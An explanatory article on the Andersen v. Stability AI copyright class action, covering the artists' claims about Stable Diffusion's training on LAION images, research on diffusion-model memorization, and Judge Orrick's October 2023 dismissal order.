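# Andersen v. Stability AI: the artists' class action and the October 2023 dismissal ruling

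## The January 2023 lawsuit: who sued whom, and for what

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is a copyright lawsuit over Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. Three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, filed it in federal court in San Francisco on 13 January 2023. They sued Stability AI, the London company that released the program, along with Midjourney and DeviantArt, which sold their own image generators. The artists alleged that Stability had copied billions of pictures from the web without permission, including theirs, and had trained Stable Diffusion on the copies. They filed the case as a proposed class action, which means they asked to represent a larger group of artists but a judge must first certify the class.

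Bloomberg Law's *AI Art Generators Hit With Copyright Suit Over Artists' Images* (2023) called the suit "first-of-its-kind". It was the first copyright class action against makers of AI image generators, but not the first suit over generative AI. Some of the same lawyers had sued over GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes software code, in November 2022. Getty Images, the stock-photo company, sued Stability in London three days after the artists filed, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Art Faces Suits as Photo Owners Fight Online Free-for-All* (2023).

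On 30 October 2023, William Orrick, a judge on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, threw out most of the claims, largely with permission to rewrite them, but let Andersen's claim over training go forward against Stability (*Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike*, 2023). According to Ball, Lalla and colleagues in *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, he was the first federal judge to rule on such claims at this early stage. Cleary Gottlieb (2023), a law firm that represents Midjourney, described the suit as "the first of many cases" over the training of AI models. The plaintiffs added Runway AI as a defendant in their *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The case was still undecided in December 2026.

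### The artists and their lawyers

Andersen, a cartoonist and illustrator in Oregon, draws the comic strip *Sarah's Scribbles*. In the original *Complaint* (2023), she alleged that the training data included more than 200 of her works. She had registered sixteen collections with the US Copyright Office, and her lawyers attached the registrations as exhibits. McKernan, who paints in watercolor and gouache in Tennessee, alleged that the data included more than thirty of their works. Ortiz, a Puerto Rican artist in San Francisco who has worked on films, television and video games, alleged that it included at least twelve of hers. The lawyers attached no registrations for McKernan or Ortiz.

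To support these counts, the lawyers cited online search tools, including haveibeentrained.com and, for McKernan and Ortiz, a search engine that the programmer Simon Willison built with the blogger Andy Baio. Willison explains in *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* that this search engine covers 12,096,835 records, only part of the full training set. It searches captions, so a search for an artist's name may return other people's pictures whose captions mention the artist, and it misses the artist's own work when the caption omits the name.

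Two of the plaintiffs had already seen their names used with image generators. Andersen had written in the *New York Times* that typing her name into Stable Diffusion produced new images in her style. "I see a monster forming," she wrote, a line quoted in JIPEL, a New York University law journal. McKernan had posted paintings on DeviantArt for twenty years. According to Quinn, writing for a Loyola Law School review, people had produced more than 12,000 images with McKernan's name attached, and McKernan had earned nothing from them.

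The Joseph Saveri Law Firm, a San Francisco class-action firm, led the case with Matthew Butterick, a Los Angeles lawyer, writer, designer and programmer. They also brought the Copilot suit. Lockridge Grindal Nauen, a Minneapolis firm, joined them as co-counsel. Butterick (2023) announced the case on the day of filing in *We've filed a lawsuit challenging Stable Diffusion* and presented it as a step toward making AI "fair & ethical for everyone".

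### Three companies, one piece of software

The plaintiffs could sue three companies because Stability had released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 under an open-source license, which let anyone download it free and build it into another product. They alleged that all the defendants' products ran on it, so they gave one description of how it worked, as a "21st-century collage tool", and applied it to every defendant.

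Stability's own product was DreamStudio, a website where users typed a prompt and received pictures. Users paid with credits, and the minimum purchase was 1,000 credits for $10. Stability estimated that 1,000 credits would make about 5,000 images at the default settings. The plaintiffs sued two Stability companies, one British and one American, alleging that they had jointly created and trained Stable Diffusion.

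DeviantArt has run an online community for artists since 2000. On 9 November 2022 it released DreamUp, an image generator for paying members; a plan at $9.95 a month came with 200 prompts. The plaintiffs could easily tie DreamUp to Stable Diffusion, because DeviantArt's chief executive, Moti Levy, had told members in an audio session that he had chosen it. He said it was the only option the company could take and modify. In a section of the *Complaint* on what they called DeviantArt's "betrayal" of its artists, the plaintiffs alleged that the site's terms had long barred commercial use of members' work, that DeviantArt had never challenged Stability for breaking those terms, and that on the day of the audio session it added a paragraph permitting some scraping for machine learning.

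The plaintiffs knew less about Midjourney, a San Francisco company that offered its image generator through the chat service Discord. In one paragraph they alleged outright that its product "relies on Stable Diffusion as its underlying software engine". Elsewhere they made their allegations "on information and belief", meaning that they believed them but lacked first-hand knowledge. These were that some versions of the product had used Stable Diffusion, and that Midjourney had trained the current version on a subset of the images used to train Stable Diffusion. Much of their support came from remarks by Midjourney's founder, David Holz, who had described its data as "a big scrape of the internet" and said that the company used published open datasets. The plaintiffs reasoned that only LAION published open image datasets that large, so Midjourney must have used LAION's. They did not make clear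 whether they meant to hold Midjourney liable for running Stable Diffusion inside its product or for training a separate model on the same images.

### Where the training images came from

LAION is a nonprofit in Hamburg that gives away datasets for training AI. Its LAION-5B dataset, released in March 2022, consists of 5.85 billion image links with captions, 2.32 billion of them in English, according to the paper *LAION-5B* (2022). LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each image matched its caption. Discarding the poor matches cut more than 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion, according to the group's announcement, *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022).

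The dataset contains links to images rather than the images themselves. Anyone who wants to train a model on LAION-5B must first download the images, which matters in a copyright case because each download makes a copy. LAION had also downloaded them to score them, though it wrote in the datasheet to *LAION-5B* that it did not save the raw data. The plaintiffs were imprecise about this. They alleged in one place that Stability had scraped the images and in another that LAION's images "were copied or scraped" from the web, and later they described the datasets as "simply lists of URLs".

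They alleged more firmly that Stability had paid LAION to create LAION-5B, and that the dataset would not exist without that payment. LAION's records partly support the first claim but not the second. The datasheet names two sponsors, Stability and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Beaumont thanks both, and a third sponsor called doodlebot, for computing resources. *LAION Roars*, an article about the group, reports a donation of between $9,000 and $10,000 from Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, alongside crowdfunding and a gift of unspecified size from Hugging Face.

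The plaintiffs also alleged that Stability had paid for LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of the better-looking images in LAION-5B, and that testers of Stable Diffusion had rated these images. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a more automatic process, in which LAION trained a model to predict the score from 1 to 10 that people would give an image, then ran it on the images with English captions. The 600 million images with a predicted score of 5 or more make up one set, and the 12 million of those with a score of 6 or more make up another. A team led by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser used the larger set to train the first version of Stable Diffusion.

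The plaintiffs gave two inconsistent figures for how many of the 600 million training images came from DeviantArt: "one out of every fifty images", which would be 12 million, and 3.3 million. The smaller figure can be traced to Baio and Willison, who examined the 12 million images in the top-scoring set and found that about 67,000 came from DeviantArt. Synthedia's *Deviant Art Bans AI Models from Using Website Images* repeats that count. It amounts to 0.55 percent, or roughly one image in 180, and 0.55 percent of 600 million is 3.3 million. The "one in fifty" is probably a mistake. The sample was a fiftieth of the full set, and someone seems to have taken that for DeviantArt's share. Even the 3.3 million figure assumes that DeviantArt's images were as common in the full set as among its highest-scoring images, which may well be wrong for a site full of artists.

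### The eight claims

The plaintiffs brought eight legal claims based on these facts. Two were for copyright infringement, one direct, meaning copying by the defendant, and one vicarious, meaning copying by others that the defendant can control and profits from. The plaintiffs also relied on the rule that only a copyright owner may authorize a derivative work, which is a work based on an earlier one, such as a translation or adaptation. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids removing copyright management information (CMI) in certain circumstances. CMI is identifying information attached to a work, such as the author's name. The right of publicity protects a person's name and likeness against commercial use without consent, and California recognizes it in both statute and judge-made common law.

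| Claim | Defendants | What the plaintiffs said was done |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copyright infringement | All | The companies copied the artists' works, made derivative works from them, and distributed, performed and displayed them without a license |
| Vicarious copyright infringement | All | "Imposters" typed artists' names into the products, then sold the resulting "Fakes" as the artists' own work |
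| Removal of CMI | All | The companies stripped names, titles, copyright notices and signatures from works in training, and designed Stable Diffusion to leave them out of its pictures |
| Statutory right of publicity | All | The companies knowingly used the artists' names to advertise and sell products that make art "in the style" of those artists |
| Common-law right of publicity | All | The companies exploited the artists' names and "artistic identities", which extend beyond any single picture |
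| Unfair competition | All | The companies did business unlawfully by infringing copyrights and removing CMI |
| Declaratory relief | All | The companies' conduct broke the copyright, CMI, publicity and unfair-competition statutes, and the court should declare so |
| Breach of contract | DeviantArt only | DeviantArt shared, sold and used members' personal data in breach of its own terms of service and privacy policy |

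The direct infringement claim included several theories. The plaintiffs objected to the copying of pictures for training. They also argued that the products were derivative works because each contained copies of the training images, and that every picture the products made was a derivative work too. The training theory concerns whoever collected the pictures and built the model, while the output theory would cover anything a user generates, however little it resembles an existing work.

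In their account of the facts, the plaintiffs complained that DeviantArt had failed to protect its members' art, but all four breaches they listed under their contract claim concern personal data.

### The proposed classes and the remedies

The plaintiffs proposed two main classes with identical definitions, one to seek an injunction and one to seek damages. Each would include every person or entity "nationalized and/or domiciled in the United States" with a copyright interest in any work used to train a version of the defendants' products. A subclass would cover members of the damages class who had a DeviantArt account and had posted copyrighted work there that was used for training. The definitions do not mention registration. In the *Complaint*, the plaintiffs estimated that there were "at least thousands" of members; Butterick wrote of "thousands—possibly millions".

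The plaintiffs asked for a jury trial, damages under the copyright and CMI statutes, punitive damages on the publicity and unfair-competition claims, and their legal costs. They also sought a permanent injunction requiring the companies, among other things, to change their products so that any output incorporating a work that had carried CMI would keep it. The demand for judgment gives no total for damages. The $5 billion figure that circulated at the time came from Butterick, who multiplied five billion images by a nominal $1 each.

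The plaintiffs listed fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying, among the questions common to the class. They expected the companies to raise it as a defense.

### What a complaint has to do

The three companies first challenged the complaint, each filing a motion to dismiss on 18 April 2023, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Art Generators Tell Judge to Nix Artists' Copyright Lawsuit* (2023) reported. In such a motion, a defendant asks the judge to end claims at the outset because the complaint, even if the facts it alleges are true, does not state a plausible legal claim.

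Orrick set out the test for a motion to dismiss at the start of his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A plaintiff must allege facts from which a judge can reasonably infer that the defendant is liable. This requires "more than a sheer possibility" of unlawful conduct, but not proof. The judge accepts factual allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, but does not assume that bare conclusions are true. For example, "Stability violated my rights" is a conclusion that needs support from factual allegations such as "Stability downloaded my drawings."

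If a claim fails this test, the judge should normally let the plaintiffs rewrite it and file it again, even if they haven't asked to. This permission is called "leave to amend". A judge can refuse it if no additional facts could fix the claim, or if the plaintiffs have acted in bad faith, delayed unduly or repeatedly failed to fix the same defects. Plaintiffs ordinarily cannot refile a claim that a judge dismisses "with prejudice".

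The owner of a US work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing for copyright infringement. McKernan and Ortiz did not dispute that they had registered none of the images at issue. Their lawyer said at a hearing on 19 July 2023 that they were not asserting copyright claims, and Orrick dismissed those claims with prejudice.

In its own motion, Stability disputed the plaintiffs' account of what Stable Diffusion does with its training images, but it accepted that Orrick could not decide at that stage whether the account was true.

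## The claim that Stable Diffusion is a "collage tool"

The account that Stability disputed takes up paragraphs 65 to 100 of the *Complaint*. The plaintiffs needed it to show that the products and their output are derivative works.

### The plaintiffs' account

The plaintiffs began with diffusion, a technique that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. A program adds random specks, or noise, to an image in a series of steps until only noise is left. According to the plaintiffs, the program records how each step changes the image and can then run the steps backwards from noise to recover the original. They illustrated this with a diagram from the 2015 paper, in which a blue spiral dissolves into noise and a slightly fuzzier red spiral emerges from it.

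The plaintiffs concluded from the diagram that a trained model stores a sequence of steps for each training image and can therefore rebuild any of them. The red spiral had lost some detail, so they compared the process to JPEG and MP3, formats that save space by discarding details people hardly notice. They called what the model stores "compressed copies" and alleged that having the model is like having a folder of billions of JPEG files, only more tightly packed.

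The plaintiffs said that a 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho and colleagues introduced a way to store training images in the model as "latent images" and blend them mathematically, and that a 2022 paper by Robin Rombach's team added a way to direct the blending with a text prompt. Given the prompt "a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream", they alleged, the program selects latent images whose captions mention dogs, baseball caps and ice cream, and combines them. In the results they printed, all the dogs seemed to be wearing caps, but only one seemed to be eating ice cream, and two seemed to be eating meat. The plaintiffs said this was because few training images were likely to show all three things together.

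The plaintiffs argued that "there is no other source of visual information entering the system", so every output derives entirely from copies of copyrighted images and is "necessarily a derivative work". Yet in paragraph 93 they conceded that, in general, no output was likely to be "a close match for any specific image in the training data", which they attributed to the blending. The concession was damaging because someone who claims that a picture infringes ordinarily has to show substantial similarity, meaning that the picture takes enough protected expression from an earlier work.

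### What the software does

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. The network consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the basic training loop. The program picks a training image, picks a noise level at random, generates some noise and mixes the two:

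noisy image = √a × original image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number *a* is close to 1 when the image has little noise and close to 0 when it is almost all noise. The network receives the noisy image and predicts the noise in it. The program measures the squared difference between the predicted noise and the actual noise, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to another image with new noise.

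In this loop, the program discards the noise after each round and uses the same weights for every image at every noise level, so it doesn't keep a list of steps for each image. To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise, then repeatedly uses the network to predict what to remove and removes part of it. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps.

Stable Diffusion also has an encoder, which shrinks each picture to a smaller grid of numbers called a latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into pixels. The network works on these smaller grids, so Stable Diffusion is called a *latent* diffusion model. CLIP, the OpenAI model that LAION used to match images with captions, turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer each prediction. The program does not search for pictures by caption, and the file that Stability released contains no collection of shrunken training images.

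The plaintiffs seem to have misread the spiral diagram in the 2015 paper as showing a model that had retrieved one item. The spiral is a plot of many data points, each of them a training example, and the trained model produces new points that fall along the same curve. The diagram therefore shows a model that has learned the overall shape of a dataset.

The plaintiffs also misread the 2020 paper. They took "progressive lossy compression" to mean a way of storing training data inside the model. Ho and colleagues used the phrase for a method of sending an image to someone who already has the model. The sender must have the image and sends it in a message separate from the model. The model encoded test images, which it had not seen in training, almost as efficiently as training images. The gap was at most 0.03 bits per color value, out of a total of about 3.7. A model that worked by storing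 its training images should have done far better on them than on new ones. The paper's "latents" aren't compressed either, since each is a noisy version of an image at its original size.

The plaintiffs' evidence for blending was a figure from the same paper, in which photographs of two faces merge into one convincing face. Ho and colleagues supplied both photographs, so neither came out of the model. They added noise to each, mixed the noisy versions and had the model clean up the mixture. After 500 steps of noise, the results still varied smoothly between the two faces in pose, skin tone and expression. After all 1,000, almost nothing of the sources remained and the model produced new faces. When Stable Diffusion generates an image from a text prompt, it normally starts from pure noise, so there are no source photographs to blend.

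The plaintiffs were closer to the truth about where the program's visual information comes from. Stable Diffusion can draw only because it has learned from existing pictures, although OpenAI trained CLIP on a separate collection. But copyright protects expression, not ideas. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) explains that an image model can learn concepts (a cat is a furry, four-legged animal), styles such as photorealism, and media such as oil painting, then recombine them into pictures unlike anything in its training data. A generated picture of a dog may draw on millions of photographs without taking protected expression from any one of them.

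*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) warned courts about metaphors that provide "too-easy answers" to hard problems. "Collage" is one of these, since it suggests that someone could trace each part of an output to the picture it was cut from.

### The storage arithmetic

The model's file size is a separate reason to doubt that it holds a usable copy of every training image. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion has 890 million weights, which take up 3.56 gigabytes at four bytes each.

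The number of training images is less certain. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, said in 2022 that the company had taken 100 terabytes of data containing 2 billion images and "squished it down to a 2–4 gigabyte file" (quoted in Lemley and Cooper, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026). Other figures range from 160 million to 5 billion, partly because developers trained the model in stages on different selections of images. The table shows 3.56 gigabytes divided by each figure.

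| Number of images | Source of the figure | Bytes of model per image |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | Nasr and colleagues | 22 |
| 600 million | The plaintiffs, for LAION-Aesthetics | 6 |
| 2 billion | Mostaque | 1.8 |
| 5 billion | The plaintiffs, for all the images Stability allegedly copied | 0.7 |

By Mostaque's figures, the average original image was 50,000 bytes, a plausible size for an ordinary JPEG. Even 22 bytes would hold only seven uncompressed pixels, while an image at Stable Diffusion's usual size of 512 by 512 has 262,144 pixels. Ho and colleagues' method, which was designed for compression, needed about 680 bytes for a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail.

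The plaintiffs quoted a similar remark by Mostaque, that Stable Diffusion had compressed "the knowledge of over 100 terabytes of images", to support their account. Lemley and Cooper think he almost surely meant compression in the information-theory sense. Any training that yields good predictions produces a compact representation of the data, so computer scientists can accurately call this compression. That doesn't imply that anyone can unpack the model and recover the images.

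But these are averages, and a model need not divide its capacity evenly. One hundred JPEGs of 50,000 bytes each total 5 megabytes, about 0.14 percent of the model's size. Stable Diffusion could therefore retain some pictures in detail while keeping almost nothing specific about the rest.

### Recovering training images

In a paper released in January 2023, weeks after the artists sued, Nasr and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion can memorize particular training images. This means the model retains an image closely enough that someone can use the model to generate a near-copy.

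The researchers used the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training data as prompts, because they most expected to succeed with those. They generated 500 images for each caption, or 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they suspected memorization when at least 10 of a caption's 500 images were nearly identical. They then compared those images with the training images pixel by pixel.

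The researchers identified 94 near-copies through this comparison and found 13 more by inspecting the top 1,000 candidates by eye. They reported a total of 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. With either total, roughly one caption in 3,200 produced a near-copy of its picture. One near-copy was of a photograph of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, and the prompt was her name.

Most of the recovered pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. Repetition plausibly matters because the network can reduce its error by learning a picture that keeps appearing with the same caption. The researchers cautioned that they had deliberately looked for duplicates, so their results are little guide to how often the model memorizes rarer pictures. They also tried the 10,000 most unusual training images and recovered none. Imagen, a larger Google model trained for longer on fewer images,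 retained more. The researchers recovered 23 of Imagen's 1,000 most-duplicated training images and 3 of its 500 most unusual ones, each of which appeared only once in the data.

The results offer limited help to illustrators and painters. Photographs of recognizable people made up 58 percent of the recovered images, products for sale 17 percent, and logos or posters 14 percent, leaving about a tenth for everything else, including other art. But the test was strict. The researchers did not count a generated portrait of Barack Obama, though it was entirely recognizable, because it did not closely match any single photograph. Thirty-five percent of the recovered images carried an explicit copyright notice restricting their use.

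A looser test gives a higher rate. In *Safer Prompts*, Reißinger, Li and colleagues (2025) prompted Stable Diffusion 2 with the captions of 5,000 randomly chosen training images, and 67 of the outputs (1.3 percent) scored above their threshold for similarity to a training image. They measured similarity with CLIP, which responds to content and meaning, so two different photographs of the same subject can score highly. Their figure therefore does not count near-copies in the sense that Nasr and colleagues used. When they ran each of the captions that produced those 67 outputs 75 times, 41 percent of the new outputs exceeded the threshold. Longer instructions that stressed originality at several steps cut this to under 10 percent.

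Researchers are still working out why image models memorize. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation supported by experiments, while *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) identifies the numbers that represent the prompt as a main cause. Some earlier work tried to find the individual neurons responsible. *Finding DoRI* (2025), also circulated under a title that calls memorization "not local", disputes that approach. If memorization is spread through the network, a developer can't remove a memorized picture by deleting one part of it.

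Developers have not settled on a fix for memorization. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) proposes steering the program away from a memorized image while it generates a picture, because many developers build on models that others have trained. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, which appeared in October 2026, proposes strengthening the influence of the prompt.

### Whether a memorized image is a copy

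Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model contains a copy of any work it has memorized. By their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. US law treats an object as a copy if someone can perceive or reproduce the work from it, including with the help of a machine. They argue that a stored model that has memorized a picture meets that description. On this view, the copying happens during training, before anyone types a prompt, and a near-copy in the output is only evidence of it.

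Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote partly in answer to people who blame the user's prompt when a model reproduces a work. The economist Tyler Cowen had joked that if you measured a toothpick precisely enough, you could read the day's *New York Times* off it, so you might as well sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a model, unlike a toothpick, encodes features of the works used to train it. They also think that describing a model's contents as only "patterns" doesn't settle whether it contains copies, because a detailed enough pattern can describe an entire picture. But they stress that much of what models learn is not memorization, and they take no position on who should win the pending lawsuits.

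If a model contains a copy of a work, Lemley and Cooper explain, then creating the model is an act of copying, and so is each download of it, even if nobody ever generates the picture. This matters especially for Stable Diffusion, which Stability let anyone download. Fair use might still excuse the copying. Lemley used to represent defendants in *Andersen*. He and Cooper predict that courts will find a copy in a model only when the work is easy to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. The Lotz photograph looks like a strong candidate under such a test, much stronger than a picture that emerges only after hundreds of attempts with its exact caption.

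*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating extraction as proof that a model holds a copy. It argues that a PDF counts as a copy because standard software can open it, whereas extracting an image from a model takes prior knowledge, effort and a person who decides to do it. The paper compares extraction to reconstructing a deleted file from a hard drive. It also cites the legal scholar Oren Bracha, who thinks that Cooper and Grimmelmann focus on the physical side of copying when copyright is concerned with expression.

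Their argument is stronger in some cases than in others. Nasr and colleagues did rely on captions from the training data, which most users would not know. But the name "Ann Graham Lotz" does not indicate the pose, lighting or background in her photograph, so those details must have come from the model.

Haviv and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that memorization is a poor guide to infringement. Models can memorize generic material that copyright may not protect, such as the mannequins in clothing advertisements. They can also draw a recognizable Super Mario without reproducing any particular training image, and that may infringe. Haviv and colleagues therefore want courts and researchers to assess the outputs. Their Mario example also limits what the plaintiffs conceded in paragraph 93, because an output could infringe a cartoonist's rights in a character even if it didn't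 closely match any one drawing.

The technical evidence contradicts the claim that Stable Diffusion stores every training image, but it supports the narrower claim that people can recover some of them. After Orrick told the plaintiffs to clarify what they meant by "compressed copies", they amended their case and moved toward the narrower claim. That claim is harder to use in a class action because an artist would need evidence that the model had memorized her own work, and most members of the proposed class probably have none. Andersen's claim over copying for training does not depend on what the finished model contains.

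## The October 2023 order, claim by claim

In their motions of 18 April 2023, the companies challenged the artists' pleadings and left the lawfulness of AI training for later. In its *Motion to Dismiss* (2023), Stability AI denied that Stable Diffusion "stores" images or is a "collage tool", but sought dismissal of the direct infringement claim on narrower grounds. It argued that the artists could not sue over unregistered works, that Andersen had not said which pictures from her registered collections Stability had copied, and that the plaintiffs had not identified any output resembling their art. It did not argue that downloading registered pictures to train a model would be lawful.

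DeviantArt and Midjourney had an easier argument, since neither had built Stable Diffusion. In a reply brief, DeviantArt (2023) called it "something of a mystery" that it was a defendant. Its lawyers noted that anyone could download Stable Diffusion, yet nobody claimed to have seen a compressed copy inside it. They also wrote that the plaintiffs had called a diffusion model "an alternative" to storing copies. This misrepresents the *Complaint*, which called it "an alternative way of storing a copy". Midjourney (2023) argued that it did not "distribute" anything by running an online service, because distribution under copyright law requires a copy to change hands.

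According to Reuters' *US judge finds flaws in artists' lawsuit against AI companies*, Orrick said at the hearing on 19 July 2023 that he was inclined to dismiss most of the suit but let the artists rewrite it. He thought they could supply more facts because they had access to Stability's source code. He did not find the claim over output images plausible "at the moment", since he saw no substantial similarity between the images and the artists' work. He said Andersen's claim against Stability would probably survive. His written order reached broadly the same conclusions.

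### Registration and the search results

Orrick dismissed McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims with prejudice because neither artist had registered any copyrights and their lawyer had disclaimed such claims at the hearing. Stability had argued that they could not register later and amend, because the Supreme Court held in 2019 that registration must come before the suit. The plaintiffs did not contest this, so Orrick did not have to examine it. He let both artists amend their other claims, and both were still plaintiffs in the amended complaint (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024).

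The plaintiffs also accepted that Andersen could sue only over the sixteen collections she had registered. But she had not said which pictures in those collections Stability had used. She relied on a search for her name on haveibeentrained.com, and the companies objected that it returned hundreds of images without identifying the artists. They cited an earlier case in which the judge dismissed claims over a catalog of miniature furniture because the plaintiff had not said which works in it the defendants had copied.

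In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Orrick distinguished that case on the basis of scale. Because LAION had allegedly scraped five billion images, he found it plausible that LAION had taken every online work in Andersen's registered collections. Her search results supported the inference, and the companies could test it in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Reuters reported that at the hearing he had mentioned the same five billion images while doubting that the artists' works were "involved".

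The inference was generous, because LAION discarded most of the images it considered, so a picture could easily be online but not in LAION-5B. But Andersen also said she had recognized some of her registered works in the search results, and some were enough to state a claim.

### The training claim against Stability

Orrick let Andersen's direct infringement claim go forward. He found the plaintiffs' allegations sufficient: that Stability had copied images to train Stable Diffusion and stored compressed copies of them in the model. Stability had disputed whether the allegations about training were true, but not whether they were sufficient.

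This ruling is less significant than it may look, because Stability had not made a legal argument that training is lawful and Orrick did not have to weigh one. Stability had also asked him to dismiss the part of the claim that concerned outputs. He denied its entire motion on direct infringement, yet doubted the same theory about outputs when he turned to DeviantArt.

### "Compressed copies" and the other two companies

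The plaintiffs alleged that LAION did the scraping and that Stability trained Stable Diffusion. Their specific allegation about DeviantArt's role was that its site was a primary source of pictures for LAION-Aesthetics. Orrick held that being a source of pictures that someone else copies is not direct infringement.

In their opposition brief, the plaintiffs focused on what DeviantArt had done with the finished model. They argued that DeviantArt distributed compressed copies of the training images by building Stable Diffusion into DreamUp, and that DreamUp and all its output images were derivative works.

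The arguments about distribution and about DreamUp itself both depended on the compressed copies. The companies replied that five billion images could not possibly fit into a working program, and that the plaintiffs' own account of diffusion described mathematics that captures concepts. Orrick did not decide who was right. He found the *Complaint* unclear, because the plaintiffs had compared the model to a directory of billions of JPEG files but had also said that it stored the images by "statistical and mathematical methods". He told them to do the following if they amended:

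- Define "compressed copies", if they contended that Stable Diffusion contains them, and plead facts that make this plausible.
- Say so, and plead supporting facts, if they meant instead that Stable Diffusion contains methods for reconstructing training images, in whole or in part, to create new ones.
- Plead facts showing how DeviantArt infringes when it simply gives its customers access to Stable Diffusion. They had not said what DeviantArt modified, why using DreamUp would copy any works inside the model, or how DeviantArt "distributed" the model to people who used it through a website or app.
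- Say whether they were suing Midjourney for using Stable Diffusion, for training its own product, or for both.
- Stop lumping the "defendants" together, and name the company responsible for each act.

Orrick also suggested that the plaintiffs explain what they could and could not learn from the public code. Their lawyers had said at the hearing that they needed information Stability had not released. Stability answered that the only material that might not be public was the "weight files", which it called irrelevant to the question of compressed copies. As Orrick summarized it, this answer is strange, because any memorized picture would be stored in the weights.

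Judge Orrick hinted at how the plaintiffs could strengthen their case. If they could plausibly plead that the products let users create new works by using Andersen's name, he might more readily infer that some of her protected content remained in Stable Diffusion or that the products used that content. But if the model held only instructions that could produce a few elements of a training image, he was unsure whether DeviantArt or Midjourney could be directly liable for offering the model to customers.

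### Whether every output infringes

DeviantArt argued that an output must be substantially similar to a protected work to infringe, and that the plaintiffs had abandoned any claim of similarity by conceding that outputs were unlikely to closely match any training image. The plaintiffs replied that they did not need to show similarity. They cited *Range Road v. East Coast Foods*, a 2012 appeals court decision about copyrighted songs performed live and played from a CD. The court held that substantial similarity was irrelevant because the music companies had evidence of direct copying. The artists argued that Stability had likewise copied entire works for training, so everything the model produced from them was derivative.

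Orrick saw two problems with this argument. People had observed the performances in *Range Road*, but the artists had yet to explain what their compressed copies were. He also thought it "simply not plausible" that every training image was copyrighted, or that every DreamUp output relied on copyrighted images.

He distinguished "copyrighted" images from merely "copyrightable" ones. The distinction is confusing because US copyright begins when someone creates a work, whether or not they register it. Schrader, in *In a Blow for Artists, a Federal Judge Has Sided With Three*, took "copyrighted" to mean registered. The judge's conclusion holds either way, because some of the billions of web images will be in the public domain.

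Orrick was "not convinced" that the claim could survive without allegations of something like substantial similarity, even if the plaintiffs limited it to outputs that drew on copyrighted images. He found that the cases the plaintiffs cited supported this view. In one, a company had altered a photographer's pictures and combined them in advertising collages, and the judges called the ads derivative works partly because the pictures were still recognizable.

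Ball and colleagues slightly overstate the ruling when they write that Orrick "held" that substantial similarity applies to AI outputs. He thought the companies had made a "strong case" for dismissing the theory for good, but he let the plaintiffs try again because they had also alleged that users could make convincing "fakes". He said the companies could raise the argument again later.

The claim against Midjourney failed for the same reasons. The plaintiffs also accused Midjourney of copying pictures to train its own product, but Orrick found no facts in the complaint about that training beyond its founder's remark about using open datasets. Midjourney's lawyers also asked him to permanently dismiss the claim that it had publicly "performed" the artists' works, because copyright law gives no performance right in pictures. Orrick instead let the plaintiffs replead every theory of infringement,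 but warned that he would "not be as generous" next time.

### Vicarious infringement and CMI

A company can be vicariously liable only if someone else has directly infringed. Orrick dismissed the vicarious infringement claim against DeviantArt and Midjourney because the plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded any direct infringement involving the companies' products.

The surviving claim against Stability did not support vicarious liability, because it concerned Stability's own copying. The plaintiffs had to show that people using DreamStudio infringed, which again required them to explain the compressed copies. They had alleged that "imposters" used the products to make fakes, but not that anyone had faked a work by Andersen or any other member of the proposed class. By the time they opposed the motions to dismiss, they had largely abandoned the imposter allegation and relied instead on the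 theory that every output infringes.

The law forbids intentionally removing copyright management information (CMI), or distributing works while knowing that someone has removed it without permission. In either case, the defendant must also know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that this will cause, help or hide infringement. Stability argued that the plaintiffs had identified no work from which it had removed CMI, and had alleged no facts showing that it had the required knowledge.

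Orrick called the plaintiffs' allegations "wholly conclusory". The plaintiffs had listed general categories of CMI, such as names and signatures, without saying what each artist had attached to her own pictures. At the hearing, their lawyers stressed that developers need both an image and its accompanying text, because a model learns to associate the two. But they had pleaded nothing about the text that accompanied these three artists' images. Orrick told each plaintiff to identify the exact CMI in her works and explain which company had removed it and when. Since this instruction covered McKernan and Ortiz, they could pursue the claim without copyright registrations.

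### Publicity rights and the motion to strike

The plaintiffs kept changing their publicity claims. In the complaint, they objected to the use of both their names and their "artistic identities". In their briefs, they narrowed the claims to their names, and at the hearing they said the companies had used those names to advertise their products. Orrick dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had given no example of a company using any of their three names to advertise or sell anything.

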